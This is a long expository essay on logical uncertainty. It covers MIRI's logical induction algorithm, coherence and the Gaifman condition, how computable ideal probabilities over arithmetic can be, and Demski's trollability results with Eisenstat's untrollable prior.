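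The algorithm also makes little use of logic. If a sentence is provable, the algorithm's probabilities tend to 1 along the series formed by repeatedly adding two "not"s to the front of it, but if the sentence is independent, it is unclear whether they converge at all. The report left open whether any program could pass the generalised test and also converge to coherent probabilities.

### Logical relations and frequencies

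In 2016 MIRI presented separate solutions for these two requirements. *Inductive coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, dealt with logical relations. Its condition applies to sequences that a program can generate quickly, and compares the nth item with the probabilities on day n:

- the probability of a contradiction must tend to 0;
- if each sentence provably implies the next, their probabilities must converge;
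- if exactly one sentence in each group of three is provably true, the three probabilities must add up to 1 in the limit.

The reasoner must begin to respect these patterns even if the proof of each instance comes much later. Coherence in the limit is weaker because it doesn't restrict the probabilities before the proofs are found.

The companion paper, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, dealt with frequencies, modelled as predictions whose results may arrive after any length of time. Garrabrant and colleagues show why such delays cause trouble with an example in which claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each block are all true if the block's own very remote digit of pi is even, and all false otherwise. Anyone who can't compute these digits should give each claim probability 1/2. But if a block of a billion claims turns out true, nearly all the claims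 so far will be true, and a forecaster who always said "true" will look much better than one who said 1/2, though the next block may reverse that ranking.

A billion claims that all depend on the same digit provide only one piece of evidence. The 2016 algorithm therefore compares forecasters on sparse subsequences, in which each result is known before the next prediction is due. In the example, that leaves about one claim from each block. This method helps with frequencies and another helps with logical relations, but neither does both.

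### Prices, theorems and traders

Logical induction, published later in 2016, achieved both with one rule about betting. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every share and must buy or sell at that price. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence.

A separate program, the deductive process, releases theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have released all the theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters. The reasoner receives no other information about mathematics.

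The reasoner's opponents are traders. A trader is a program that produces a plan for each day, stating how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at every possible set of prices. It must produce the plan for day n in time polynomial in n. The size of each order must also vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny price change can't cause a sudden jump.

A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each assignment of true and false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem released so far true. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

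A trader can profit without holding shares in any provable sentence. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process outputs "A or B", at least one of them is true in every remaining assignment, so the holdings are worth at least $10. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

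The rule is a weaker form of the ban on Dutch books. Someone who has calculated a digit may still win money from the reasoner, but no efficient method of betting can make unlimited gains with limited risk.

### A trader that forces prices up

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this in general. For each input n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and PA can prove it by tracing the program's run, but the proofs quickly become enormous as n grows.

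Suppose also that the price of the nth sentence on day n is 80 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could exploit this as follows:

1. Wait for a day n when the nth sentence costs at most 80 cents, and buy one share.
2. Buy nothing more until the deductive process has settled that sentence.
3. Count the share as worth $1, a gain of at least 20 cents, and start again.

If the trader buys a share on day 10 and the proof arrives on day 1,000, it makes 20 cents. It may then buy a share in the thousandth sentence and wait until day 1,000,000 to make another 20 cents. It never has more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than $1, but its gains grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore price the nth sentence above 80 cents on every day n after some point. The same argument works for any other price below $1, so the prices tend to $1.

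The full proof by Garrabrant and colleagues adds two refinements. The trader buys part of a share when the price is only slightly too low, so its plan is continuous. To stay within its time limit, it also uses a quick check for whether a sentence is still open, which may detect a proof late but never too early.

The trader only needs a quick way to write down sentences that all turn out to be provable, and it doesn't have to understand the slow program. A logical inductor thus learns to trust a reliable source of theorems before it can check them. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results.

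Similar traders enforce the two requirements of 2016. If the prices of the ten claims about an unknown digit add up to $1.20, a trader can sell one share of each for that total and pay out only $1 when the digit is known. If claims that are true 10% of the time regularly cost 5 cents, a trader can buy them and gain about 5 cents each on average. So the ten prices eventually add up to $1, and each settles at about 10 cents, provided that no efficient strategy can find a group of these claims that is true more or less often than the rest.

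That proviso rules out the most obvious example, the nth digit of pi, because a trader has time to calculate it by day n. The paper instead uses the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. As with the Benford test, nobody has proved that these digits are unpredictable.

### Building prices that no trader can beat

The construction starts with a single trader and looks for prices at which the trader can't make money. Each sentence's price is adjusted by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, with the result cut off at 0 or 1. For example, if the trader orders 0.7 minus the price, then at a price of 0.5 it orders 0.2 shares. The adjusted price is 0.7, at which it orders nothing. With many sentences, each order may depend on all the prices, but because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's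 fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Traders' plans must vary continuously with prices because sentences can refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would leave no stable price. With continuous plans, a stable price exists, and a logical inductor's prices for such sentences tend to 50 cents.

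A program can approximate the stable prices closely enough by trying one list of fractions after another. On day n, the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars at the approximate prices, so its total gains stay below $1.

The remaining task is to deal with all the traders at once:

1. List every program together with every possible time limit of the permitted kind. If a program fails to produce a valid plan in time, it makes no trade that day.
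2. Make a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget.
3. Give the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k + b), bring in trader k on day k, and add all the weighted orders together.

The paper calls the resulting large trader a trading firm. The budgets limit the weighted losses of all the copies to a total of at most $2, so one trader's losses can't wipe out another's gains. If any one trader could make unlimited gains at a limited risk, the firm would too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited amount is still unlimited. But the algorithm sets each day's prices to keep the firm's total gains below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the prices.

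Traders that find mistakes move the prices, and those that lose money run out of budget, so the algorithm never has to decide which traders reason well.

### Seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm with seventeen properties that they and earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| A program can carry it out; nobody can exploit it in practice | Built into the definition and construction |
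| Coherence in the limit, approximate coherence before then, learning from frequencies, and calibration | Follow from the betting rule |
| No unfounded certainty about single sentences or whole theories, and predictions that eventually match Solomonoff's | Follow from the betting rule |
| Roughly Bayesian conditional probabilities, knowledge of its own beliefs, and trust in its future beliefs | Follow from the betting rule |
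| The Gaifman condition | Impossible for a computable method that is coherent in the limit |
| Efficiency, and the ability to concentrate on questions that matter to a decision | Not met |
| Sensible answers to counterpossibles, and credit for explaining old evidence | Unclear |

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account from a year later, lists only the algorithm's twelve properties.

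Ten properties follow from a rule designed for something else, and this is the best argument that the rule captures part of good reasoning. But several of them are weaker than their names suggest. Calibration, for example, normally means that about 80% of the claims given probability 0.8 are true. For a logical inductor, this holds in the long run if the frequency of true claims converges. In the example with growing blocks, it may never converge, and the guarantee is only that the frequency comes arbitrarily close to the right value again and again, though it can be far off in between.

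### What the long run leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days. For example, every price on day 23 could be set to 0. The definition therefore doesn't restrict what a reasoner believes on any given day, so Savage's bettor, who has to bet on a particular day, can't rely on it.

The particular algorithm meets a stricter limit than the definition requires, since its firm can never gain as much as $1, but the resulting bound is very weak. Suppose the trader that buys theorems at 80 cents is twentieth on the list. Its copy with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/2^22. Since the firm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, this copy gains less than 3 × 2^22 dollars, or about $12.6 million. At 20 cents each, it could profit from almost 63 million underpriced theorems before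 the prices had to improve. The argument also doesn't limit the number of days this could take, because the copy has to wait for a proof after each purchase.

For a theory like PA, no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to bring the price of each provable sentence close to $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any price below $1, a day after which the sentence would stay above that price if it were provable. Another program could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses any of these deadlines. If the sentence is provable, the search will find a proof. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it will eventually miss a deadline. No program can decide provability in general, so the first program can't exist.

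Mennen concludes that guarantees of this kind are useless in practice and suggests giving probabilities only to sentences that some known procedure would settle. The impossibility argument doesn't cover that case, because it relies on a timetable that also applies to unprovable sentences. One could easily change the algorithm so that trading in a sentence starts only after a proof that the sentence can be settled. Mennen admits that this would not improve anything by itself, but hopes that a narrower task allows a different method with useful time bounds.

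The algorithm is also extremely slow. To check whether a list of prices is acceptable, it goes through every combination of truth values for the sentences that its traders mention. A bettor who cares about one digit can't make it work on that digit alone, and it doesn't weigh the benefit of another day's computation against the effort. It therefore doesn't answer Savage's question about how to account for the effort of thinking.

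A different problem is that the betting rule barely constrains the price of a single independent sentence. The price of "PA is consistent" must settle strictly between $0 and $1. There is also a lower bound that depends on how short a program can print the sentence, but it includes an unknown constant and is tiny for all but the simplest sentences. One logical inductor could therefore settle at 1 cent and another at 99. They would agree on more practical matters, because both would come to expect that a search for a contradiction in PA will not succeed by day n, or within 2^n steps or any other number of steps that a program can calculate from n.

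Mennen also objects that all the evidence comes from proofs in one formal system, whereas mathematicians also draw on physical experiments and their own intuitions. One can add a new axiom by conditioning on it, and the conditional prices still form a logical inductor. This helps once someone has decided to accept the axiom, but it doesn't determine how much an experiment should count in the axiom's favour.

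Another question is whether the method can use randomised algorithms. Randomised programs could quickly test whether a large number is prime, with a small chance of error, before anyone had found a fast method that is always right. The traders are deterministic, but Mennen answers that they can use pseudorandom numbers instead and expects them to lose little by doing so. Garrabrant and colleagues add that one could supply the market with a random bit each day.

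"Logical Induction" doesn't offer its algorithm for practical use. It compares the algorithm to Solomonoff's method of prediction, which no computer can carry out. The basic idea of that method, combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones, is nevertheless common in statistics and machine learning. Logical induction extends this idea to contributors that don't predict anything. For example, a trader that notices that A and "not A" cost 70 cents in total can improve the prices without knowing what A means. The definition also works with stricter time limits for traders, which would give faster but less capable reasoners.

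However, the way prices change is hard to interpret. Garrabrant and colleagues concede in the shorter account that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent" and that a more principled understanding may be possible. A mathematician can explain why a partial result makes a conjecture more likely, whereas the algorithm moves the price because a huge mixture of programs would otherwise have made money.

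The heuristic estimators that Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed are meant to supply such reasons. An estimator is supposed to assess an argument on its content, whereas a logical inductor gives weight to a method because of its past success. Assessing content would be more useful for a question without a long series of similar cases, but the estimators still lack a complete theory, while logical induction has a working definition and an algorithm proven to satisfy it.

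## Whether the ideal probabilities can be computed

A program can calculate a logical inductor's prices for any given day, but not the values to which those prices converge. Demski's prior is uncomputable in the same way. How useful such an ideal is to a reasoner that can never compute it depends on how far from computable it is.

### Computable, approximable, definable

Let P be an assignment of ideal probabilities to sentences.

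- P is computable if some program, given a sentence A and a permitted error, prints a fraction within that error of P(A) and stops.
- P is computably approximable if some program prints an endless series of fractions that converges to P(A). The program may never know how close it has come.
- P is definable in arithmetic if a formula in the language of PA picks out, for each sentence and each permitted error, a fraction that close to P(A). No program has to be able to find the fraction.

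Every computable assignment is approximable, and every approximable assignment is definable, but neither converse holds. For example, an approximable assignment may not be computable. A crude program that gives each sentence 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 from then on, converges to values that no program can compute, because no program can decide which sentences are provable.

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks definitions by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in them. Computable functions are at level Δ1, and approximable ones are at Δ2. The hierarchy also ranks sentences. A Pi-2 sentence has the form "for every m there is an n such that a checkable property holds of m and n". The twin prime conjecture is one, because it means that for every m there is a pair of twin primes above m. No finite search can refute it, whereas a single counterexample would refute a Pi-1 sentence such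 as Goldbach's conjecture.

### Why no coherent assignment is computable

Suppose a program could compute a coherent P that gives the axioms of PA probability 1. Another program could then use it to build a completion of PA:

1. Go through all sentences in order, and let K be the conjunction of those accepted so far. P(K) is above 0.
2. For the next sentence A, P(K and A) and P(K and not A) add up to P(K), so at least one of them is above 0. Calculate both with smaller and smaller errors until one is definitely above 0.
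3. Accept A or "not A" accordingly, and continue.

The accepted sentences never contradict PA, because a coherent assignment gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. They form a completion of PA, and the program can decide whether any given sentence belongs to it.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in the stronger form that Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, implies that no program can compute a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic (PA). If one could, we could write a program R that looks up whether the completion contains the sentence "R outputs 1", then outputs 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. R's run would be a finite calculation, so PA could prove what R outputs, and the completion would have to contain the correct answer. That is impossible, because R outputs 1 exactly when the completion doesn't contain "R outputs 1".

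This route from probabilities to completions comes from *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026). The philosopher Hilary Putnam had asked for an inductive logic whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities a learning machine could use.

The result also explains why no program can calculate how close logical induction's estimates are on each day. Such a program could compute P, so no approximation to coherent beliefs about PA can come with a calculable error bound. A program also cannot produce lower bounds that rise towards each sentence's probability, because the lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A. For example, if A has probability at least 0.29 and "not A" at least 0.70, then P(A) lies between 0.29 and 0.30. Further work would narrow the gap as much as one liked, so the program would again be computing P.

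### Arithmetic as a fixed background

The Gaifman condition puts the ideal much further from being computable. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) uses the condition in a theory of learning from experience. The paper starts with the language of arithmetic and adds a few empirical symbols, such as a predicate H for which H(13) means that the thirteenth coin toss lands heads. Every possible world contains only the natural numbers, and addition and multiplication are the same in all of them, so the worlds differ only in the interpretation of the empirical symbols.

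Suppose someone gives probability 0.1 to the law that every toss lands heads, and otherwise treats the coin as fair. Ten heads in a row then have probability 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.1009. After seeing them, the person gives the law probability 0.1/0.1009, or about 0.99. Gaifman and Snir prove more generally that if the observations eventually distinguish any two worlds, the probability of each hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds with total probability 0. Gaifman and Snir call such assurances "inner answers", because the exceptions are negligible only by the reasoner's own probabilities.

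Every arithmetical truth holds in all these worlds and so has probability 1. Gaifman and Snir observe that no formula of arithmetic can therefore define P for all sentences. Such a formula would let arithmetic define its own truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If a formula defined P, one could use Gödel's method of self-reference to write a sentence T equivalent to "P(T) is at most 1/2". If T were true, P(T) would be 1, making T false. If T were false, P(T) would be 0, making T true.

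They avoid this problem by classifying P according to its values on elementary sentences, such as "toss 13 lands heads and toss 14 lands tails". These values determine all the others and can be very simple. For a fair coin, each possible combination of results for k tosses has probability 1/2^k.

Even by this measure, they show, a prior that rules out fewer hypotheses must be harder to define. Putnam used a related argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Take any prior for coin tosses whose elementary values a program can compute. Another program can generate a sequence by always choosing the outcome that is less likely according to a close approximation of the prior. The prior gives the first n tosses of this sequence a probability of at most about 1/2^n. By the Gaifman condition, it gives probability 0 to the law that the tosses follow the sequence forever. No evidence can raise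 that probability, although the law is consistent and a program can generate its predictions.

Mercier and colleagues object that such priors can be defined only over sentences with no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, even though arithmetic was included to express richer hypotheses. This is a little harsh, since the elementary values do fix the probabilities of the richer hypotheses. But the objection is serious for anyone interested in logical uncertainty. The fair-coin prior is easy to compute only because the measure of difficulty excludes every sentence about pi.

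### Dropping the fixed numbers

The problem could come from assuming that all worlds contain only the ordinary numbers, or from assuming the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues show that the Gaifman condition is enough to cause it by itself, even when P ranges over all models of PA.

The condition settles each "for every" and "there is" in turn. For the conjecture about prime pairs, it first settles whether there is a pair above each m, and then whether this holds for every m. A reasoner who is certain of PA therefore gives every sentence of arithmetic probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This makes P coincide with arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem shows cannot be defined in arithmetic.

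Mercier and colleagues also claim that the assumption about ordinary numbers implies the Gaifman condition, which seems too strong. In a lottery with one ticket for every natural number, someone may be certain that exactly one ticket wins and still give each ticket probability 0. This breaks the condition, because the probability that one of the first n tickets wins is 0 for every n. But it need not break the other rules, which involve sums over only finitely many alternatives. Their proof relies on a lemma that Gaifman and Snir established for probabilities that already satisfy the condition. The slip does not affect the impossibility result, since fixing the numbers already makes every arithmetical truth certain.

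Their replacement refers to proof instead of truth. It amounts to coherence with certainty of PA, as in Garrabrant's first approach, without the Gaifman condition.

To show that such probabilities can be defined, they use a construction that Solomon Feferman studied in 1960. It starts with the theorems of PA and goes through all sentences in order, adding each one, or its negation if the sentences already present refute it. A program can approximate the result by searching for refutations and revising the list whenever it finds one. Its answer for each sentence changes only finitely many times, so the completion is at level Δ2, and so are the probabilities that give 1 to its members and 0 to everything else.

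Conditioning can't change probabilities that are all 0 or 1. The paper therefore mixes several completions that begin from different empirical claims. For example, one might contain "the first toss lands heads" and another "the first toss lands tails", each with weight 1/2. The mixture is still Δ2, and no coherent assignment that gives every axiom of PA probability 1 is lower in the arithmetical hierarchy.

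Mercier and colleagues find this "wholly unsatisfying". The program cannot determine at any finite stage whether its estimate is near the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low, and "a miss here is as good as a mile". They accept that statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but statisticians usually know how fast the error shrinks.

Their complaint is fair if one has only the limit. Demski's prior is at the same level and does better than a mixture of finitely many completions, which gives probability 0 to infinitely many consistent sentences, but it doesn't determine what to believe before the limit either. Logical induction does constrain beliefs before the limit, but those constraints come from the betting rule, not from the ideal. An ideal of this kind is therefore useful mainly for ruling out methods that converge to incoherent beliefs. It gives no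 reason to prefer one of the remaining methods to another.

The paper suggests looking next at impossible worlds, and requiring only that B have probability 1 given A and "if A then B". PA's theorems all follow from its axioms and those of logic by modus ponens, so a reasoner who is certain of these axioms and obeys the rule for every A and B is certain of every theorem. To avoid this, the rule would have to be limited to conditionals that the reasoner has actually considered.

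### Sawin and Demski's theorem

A compromise would keep the Gaifman condition only for Pi-1 sentences, where it seems most reasonable, since someone who has seen example after example of a true generalisation should surely become confident of it. In a report written in 2013, which MIRI released in 2014, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed a problem with this compromise. If a program's estimates converge, the limit is 1 for every true Pi-1 sentence, and the limits have some plausible coherence properties, then some short, true Pi-2 sentences have limits as close to 0 as one likes.

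A version of the argument needs only one coherence property, that the probabilities of two sentences add up to at most 1 if PA proves that they are not both true. Let D be the sentence "for every k above 0, there is a day after day k on which the program's estimate for D is below 1/k". D is a Pi-2 sentence because running the program is enough to check its estimate for a given day.

1. Suppose D is false. Then for some k, the estimate for D is at least 1/k on every day after day k, so its limit is above 0.
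2. For that k, "the estimate for D is at least 1/k on every day after day k" is a true Pi-1 sentence, so it has probability 1.
3. This sentence and D exclude each other, so D has probability 0, which contradicts step 1.
4. D is therefore true. Its estimates keep falling below every 1/k, and since they converge, their limit is 0.

The program thus comes to disbelieve a true sentence that is not much longer than its own code.

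The compromise is impossible if full coherence is required. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also assign probability 1 in the limit to every true Pi-1 sentence. Another self-referring sentence shows why. Let S be the sentence "on the first steady day, the estimate for S is below 1/2", where a day is steady if every later estimate for S is within 1/8 of that day's estimate.

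The estimates converge, so there is a first steady day, say day 500. "Day 500 is steady" is a true Pi-1 sentence and has probability 1. PA can prove by calculation that no earlier day is steady, and can calculate the estimate on day 500. Coherence then requires S to have probability 1 if that estimate is below 1/2, and probability 0 otherwise. But after day 500 the estimate never rises above 5/8 in the first case and never falls below 3/8 in the second, so it cannot converge to the required probability.

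A formula of arithmetic can still define coherent probabilities that assign probability 1 to every true Pi-1 sentence. Feferman's construction, applied to the axioms of PA and all those sentences, gives such a formula. Each additional requirement therefore moves the ideal further from what a program can do.

| What the ideal must satisfy | How close one can get to it |
|---|---|
| Coherence and certainty of PA | A program's estimates can converge to it, with no calculable error bound |
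| Coherence, certainty of PA, and certainty of every true Pi-1 sentence | No program's estimates converge to it, but a formula of arithmetic can define it |
| Coherence, certainty of PA, and the Gaifman condition for all sentences | No formula of arithmetic can define it |

### Goldbach's conjecture after endless checks

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true and someone checks even numbers forever. Whether PA proves the conjecture determines what the approaches allow that person to believe.

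| Approach | If PA proves it | If it is independent of PA |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence with the Gaifman condition | 1 before the first check | 1 before the first check |
| Demski's prior | 1 before the first check | A fixed value between 0 and 1, which no check changes |
| Hacking's axioms | 1 once the person knows a proof | Checks may raise it towards 1, or towards some lower value |
| Kosoy's bounded depth | 1 once the depth reaches the length of the relevant contradiction | Below 1 at every depth |
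| Unrestricted impossible worlds | Any value | Any value |
| Logical induction | The price tends to $1 | The price tends to a value strictly between $0 and $1 |

Under Hacking's axioms, whether a person's confidence in the conjecture tends to 1 as more cases are verified depends on their starting probabilities. It does so only if the initial probability that the first n cases all hold falls, as n grows, to the initial probability of the conjecture.

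A reasoner confined to a finite set of sentences has only finitely many cases to check, so endless checking doesn't arise. Gaifman later worked on this kind of limit in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004), which sketches a way to give probabilities to sentences of pure arithmetic. For those sentences, his earlier condition, combined with certainty of PA, permits only 0 and 1.

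Suppose the conjecture is independent and its price under logical induction settles at 60 cents. The remaining 40 cents is the total weight of completions in which the conjecture is false. In those completions, the counterexample must be an extra number larger than every ordinary one, so the doubt doesn't affect any search that someone could describe in advance.

### Whether to keep the Gaifman condition

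Each approach gives up some desirable property. Gaifman and Snir keep the condition and full coherence, so no program can approximate their probabilities for all sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Sawin and Demski with showing the same about the proposal in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. Logical induction and Demski's prior can be approximated only because they give up certainty about true Pi-1 sentences. Hacking, Garber and the finite approach give up coherence with everything that follows from the axioms, and impossible worlds need not obey logic at all.

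*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* defends a related rule, countable additivity, against the objection that a rule about infinitely many cases is pointless because experience is always finite. Countable additivity makes probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive alternatives. The paper answers that it is usually easier to prove a result about the limit first and improve on it afterwards, and that countable additivity can help in finding good priors for finite use. One could defend the Gaifman condition on similar grounds. Mercier and colleagues drop the condition but also see its appeal. Someone who thinks inductive logic exists to help us with the things we will actually come across may want no uncertainty to remain after the last observation.

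The condition is most convincing for natural numbers, because the list 0, 1, 2 and so on leaves none of them out. A list of observed swans may leave some out, so a little doubt about "all swans are white" could be sensible even after endless white ones. Unfortunately, no program can compute probabilities that satisfy the condition for natural numbers.

Those who would drop the condition can argue that very little is lost. A bet that Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample pays out only if someone finds one, and a logical inductor already expects that nobody will. Keeping the condition even for Pi-1 sentences means either giving up on approximation or accepting further incoherence and confident disbelief in truths such as D. D is an artificial sentence, and the theorem doesn't show that the conjecture about prime pairs would also be confidently disbelieved, but it doesn't rule that out.

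A reasoner without the condition lacks a justification for some beliefs that mathematicians hold very firmly, such as that PA is consistent. For example, a logical inductor breaks no rule if its probability for that sentence converges to 0.6.

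## Whether learning theorems one at a time makes beliefs settle

No program can be coherent with everything PA proves, but a program can easily be coherent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It could start from computable probabilities that obey only these rules, then use Bayes' rule to condition on each theorem of PA as it is proved. Each theorem rules out some impossible truth assignments, so one might expect the probabilities to settle and become fully coherent in the limit.

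Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that the beliefs of a reasoner who learns theorems one at a time need not settle. A troll, Demski's term for someone who chooses which theorems to show the reasoner and in what order, can push its confidence in an open question as high or as low as they like without saying anything false.

### Ten true theorems

Suppose the reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to A and probability 1/2 to B given A. As in the finite example with three sentences, learning that A implies B lowers P(A) to 1/3, because it removes half the weight on A and none of the weight on "not A".

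Learning "A implies B" multiplies the odds on A by P(B | A). If the troll shows ten such theorems, each with a new B that has probability 1/2 given A and the earlier theorems, the odds on A fall to 1:1,024.

Doubting a claim because of its consequences is often sensible. Demski gives the example of the axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite collections of sets. It implies that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski theorem). Someone who finds this hard to believe may trust the axiom less.

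The troll exploits this habit by choosing a B that PA proves. "A implies B" and "not A implies B" are then both theorems for any A, but the troll shows only the first. If the reasoner also saw the second, and had given B probability 1/2 when A is false, P(A) would return to 1/2. To raise P(A) instead, the troll shows only theorems of the second kind.

### Where the theorems come from

The troll needs to keep finding theorems whose probability given A is at most 1/2 for the reasoner. It can construct them using self-reference, in a way similar to the proof that no program can compute a completion of PA. Let R be a program that computes the reasoner's probability for "R outputs 1" given A, then outputs 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. PA again proves what R outputs.

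- If the probability is above 1/2, R outputs 0. "R does not output 1" is then a theorem, and its probability given A is below 1/2.
- If the probability is 1/2 or less, R outputs 1. "R outputs 1" is then a theorem, and its probability given A is at most 1/2.

Either way, the troll has a suitable B. The reasoner's probabilities are still computable after it conditions on "A implies B", so the troll can write another R and halve the odds again. Demski's own proof, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, relies on the related fact that no program can separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

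The argument assumes that the reasoner's probabilities are computable, obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and are above 0 for every theorem, since the reasoner could not condition on a theorem with probability 0. It also assumes that P(A) is strictly between 0 and 1, and that the reasoner conditions only on the theorem it sees, not on how someone chose it.

If PA proves or refutes A, the swings end when the reasoner sees the proof or refutation. Until then, a troll could raise the probability of a false claim to 99.9%, even just before the reasoner sees it refuted. If A is independent of PA, the swings may never end. Demski shows that a troll can add extra theorems to any stream of theorems so that the probabilities of some sentences repeatedly come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. This can happen even if the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA.

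### One list that works against every prior

Demski worries more about the reasoner's own search for proofs, which might find theorems in a misleading order, than about malicious people. This would be unlikely if every misleading order had to be tailored to the reasoner, as R is. But *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016) describes a single list that works against every such reasoner. For any sentence A that is independent of PA, the list contains "A implies B" for each theorem B of PA in turn. As the reasoner learns these implications, its probability for A tends to 0.

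The individual steps can be very small. If the odds on A start even and successive theorems multiply them by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the odds after 999 theorems are 1 to 1,000, although the last theorem changed them by only a tenth of a percent.

Demski shows that even a reasoner good at spotting patterns can't predict the theorems on this simple list confidently enough to keep the odds on A from falling to 0. The product of all the multipliers is the probability, given A, that every implication on the list is true. If this product were above 0, the reasoner would give positive probability to the worlds in which every theorem of PA is true. After conditioning on a finite amount of further information, it would give those worlds more than half of the total probability. Every theorem would then have a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2, which a program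 like R makes impossible.

Demski and Garrabrant say the trouble arises because a computable prior contains no correct hypothesis about mathematics. The usual guarantees that Bayesian learners converge assume that the truth is among their initial hypotheses.

The reasoner is safe from a troll if it proves the theorems first, in an order that the troll can't influence. But it then has to rely on its own order being good.

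### The logic, the conditioning or the selection

A stronger logic does not solve the problem unless it is complete. An omniscient reasoner avoids it by already giving B probability 1, but any computable prior leaves some theorems uncertain. Demski first proved his result for reasoners that use GLS, a logic of provability, and condition on "PA proves T" rather than on T itself. He chose this design so that a reasoner would respond to a proof as it would have endorsed beforehand. A troll can still push the probability of A towards 0 by lowering the probability of "PA does not refute A", since A can't be more probable than that. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski called using GLS to model limited reasoning "highly questionable".

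Limiting the reasoner to a finite list of sentences helps beliefs settle, because conditioning on a finite set of theorems gives the same result in any order. The same is true for Garber's scientist, who enters only a few sentences into the calculator. In both cases, beliefs can still swing until the last theorem is learned, and this guarantee no longer holds if the list keeps growing.

Beliefs can also settle if the agent gives up conditioning. A logical inductor's prices converge in whatever order the theorems arrive. However, Demski thinks that an agent that doesn't use Bayes' rule to revise its mathematical beliefs would want to rewrite itself, because its earlier self would not endorse the revisions. He saw a conflict between avoiding this desire to self-modify and resisting trolls.

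Someone at MIRI suggested that the mistake is ignoring where the information comes from. If someone shows us ten red balls from a pit, we learn a lot about the colours in the pit if they picked at random, and very little if they were looking for red ones. The same applies to theorems. Suppose A and B are unrelated and each has probability 1/2. A reasoner who knows that the troll always picks a true B can discard every case where B is false, whether or not A is true, so P(A) stays at 1/2 instead of falling to 1/3.

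This protects the reasoner only partially, because the troll can look for a B that the reasoner thinks is less likely if A is true than if A is false. Demski reported that he had not found a good way to model the troll's choices.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that resists trolls while using Bayes' rule and simple logic. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) explains that the prior builds random theories by Demski's method, but discards a drawn sentence only if the rules for "and", "or" and "not" show that it contradicts the earlier ones. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the resulting sequence as the theorems the reasoner will see, in order. When the nth theorem arrives, the reasoner conditions on that theorem being the nth draw.

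Every sentence A has a chance μ(A) of being drawn on a single draw, which is fixed in advance and above 0. As long as the theorems seen so far don't settle A, it could be drawn next, so P(A) is at least μ(A). "Not A" could also be drawn next, so P(A) is at most 1 − μ(not A). These limits hold whichever theorems have been seen, and in whatever order.

The troll's method fails because the reasoner now conditions on "the next draw is 'A implies B'" rather than on "A implies B" itself. "A implies B" must be true if A is false, so learning that it is true always counts against A. The draw is unlikely whether A is true or false, and counts against A much less.

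Suppose the process can draw only A, ten unrelated claims B1 to B10 and the negations of all eleven, each with equal probability. The troll proves that A implies each of the ten claims. Ordinary conditioning lowers P(A) from 1/2 to 1/1,025. Eisenstat's method lowers it to about 1/11 (ignoring the small chance of drawing the implications themselves), because A ends up true only if the process draws it before "not A" and before accepting the negation of any of the ten claims.

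A program can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy. If μ(A) and μ(not A) are both 0.01, the chance that A is still unsettled after 500 draws is less than 1 in 20,000, so the program can stop there with a known limit on its error. Demski's original prior has no such stopping point, because the sentences drawn so far may contain a contradiction with a very long proof. Searching for contradictions that depend only on "and", "or" and "not" can take exponential time, but it always ends.

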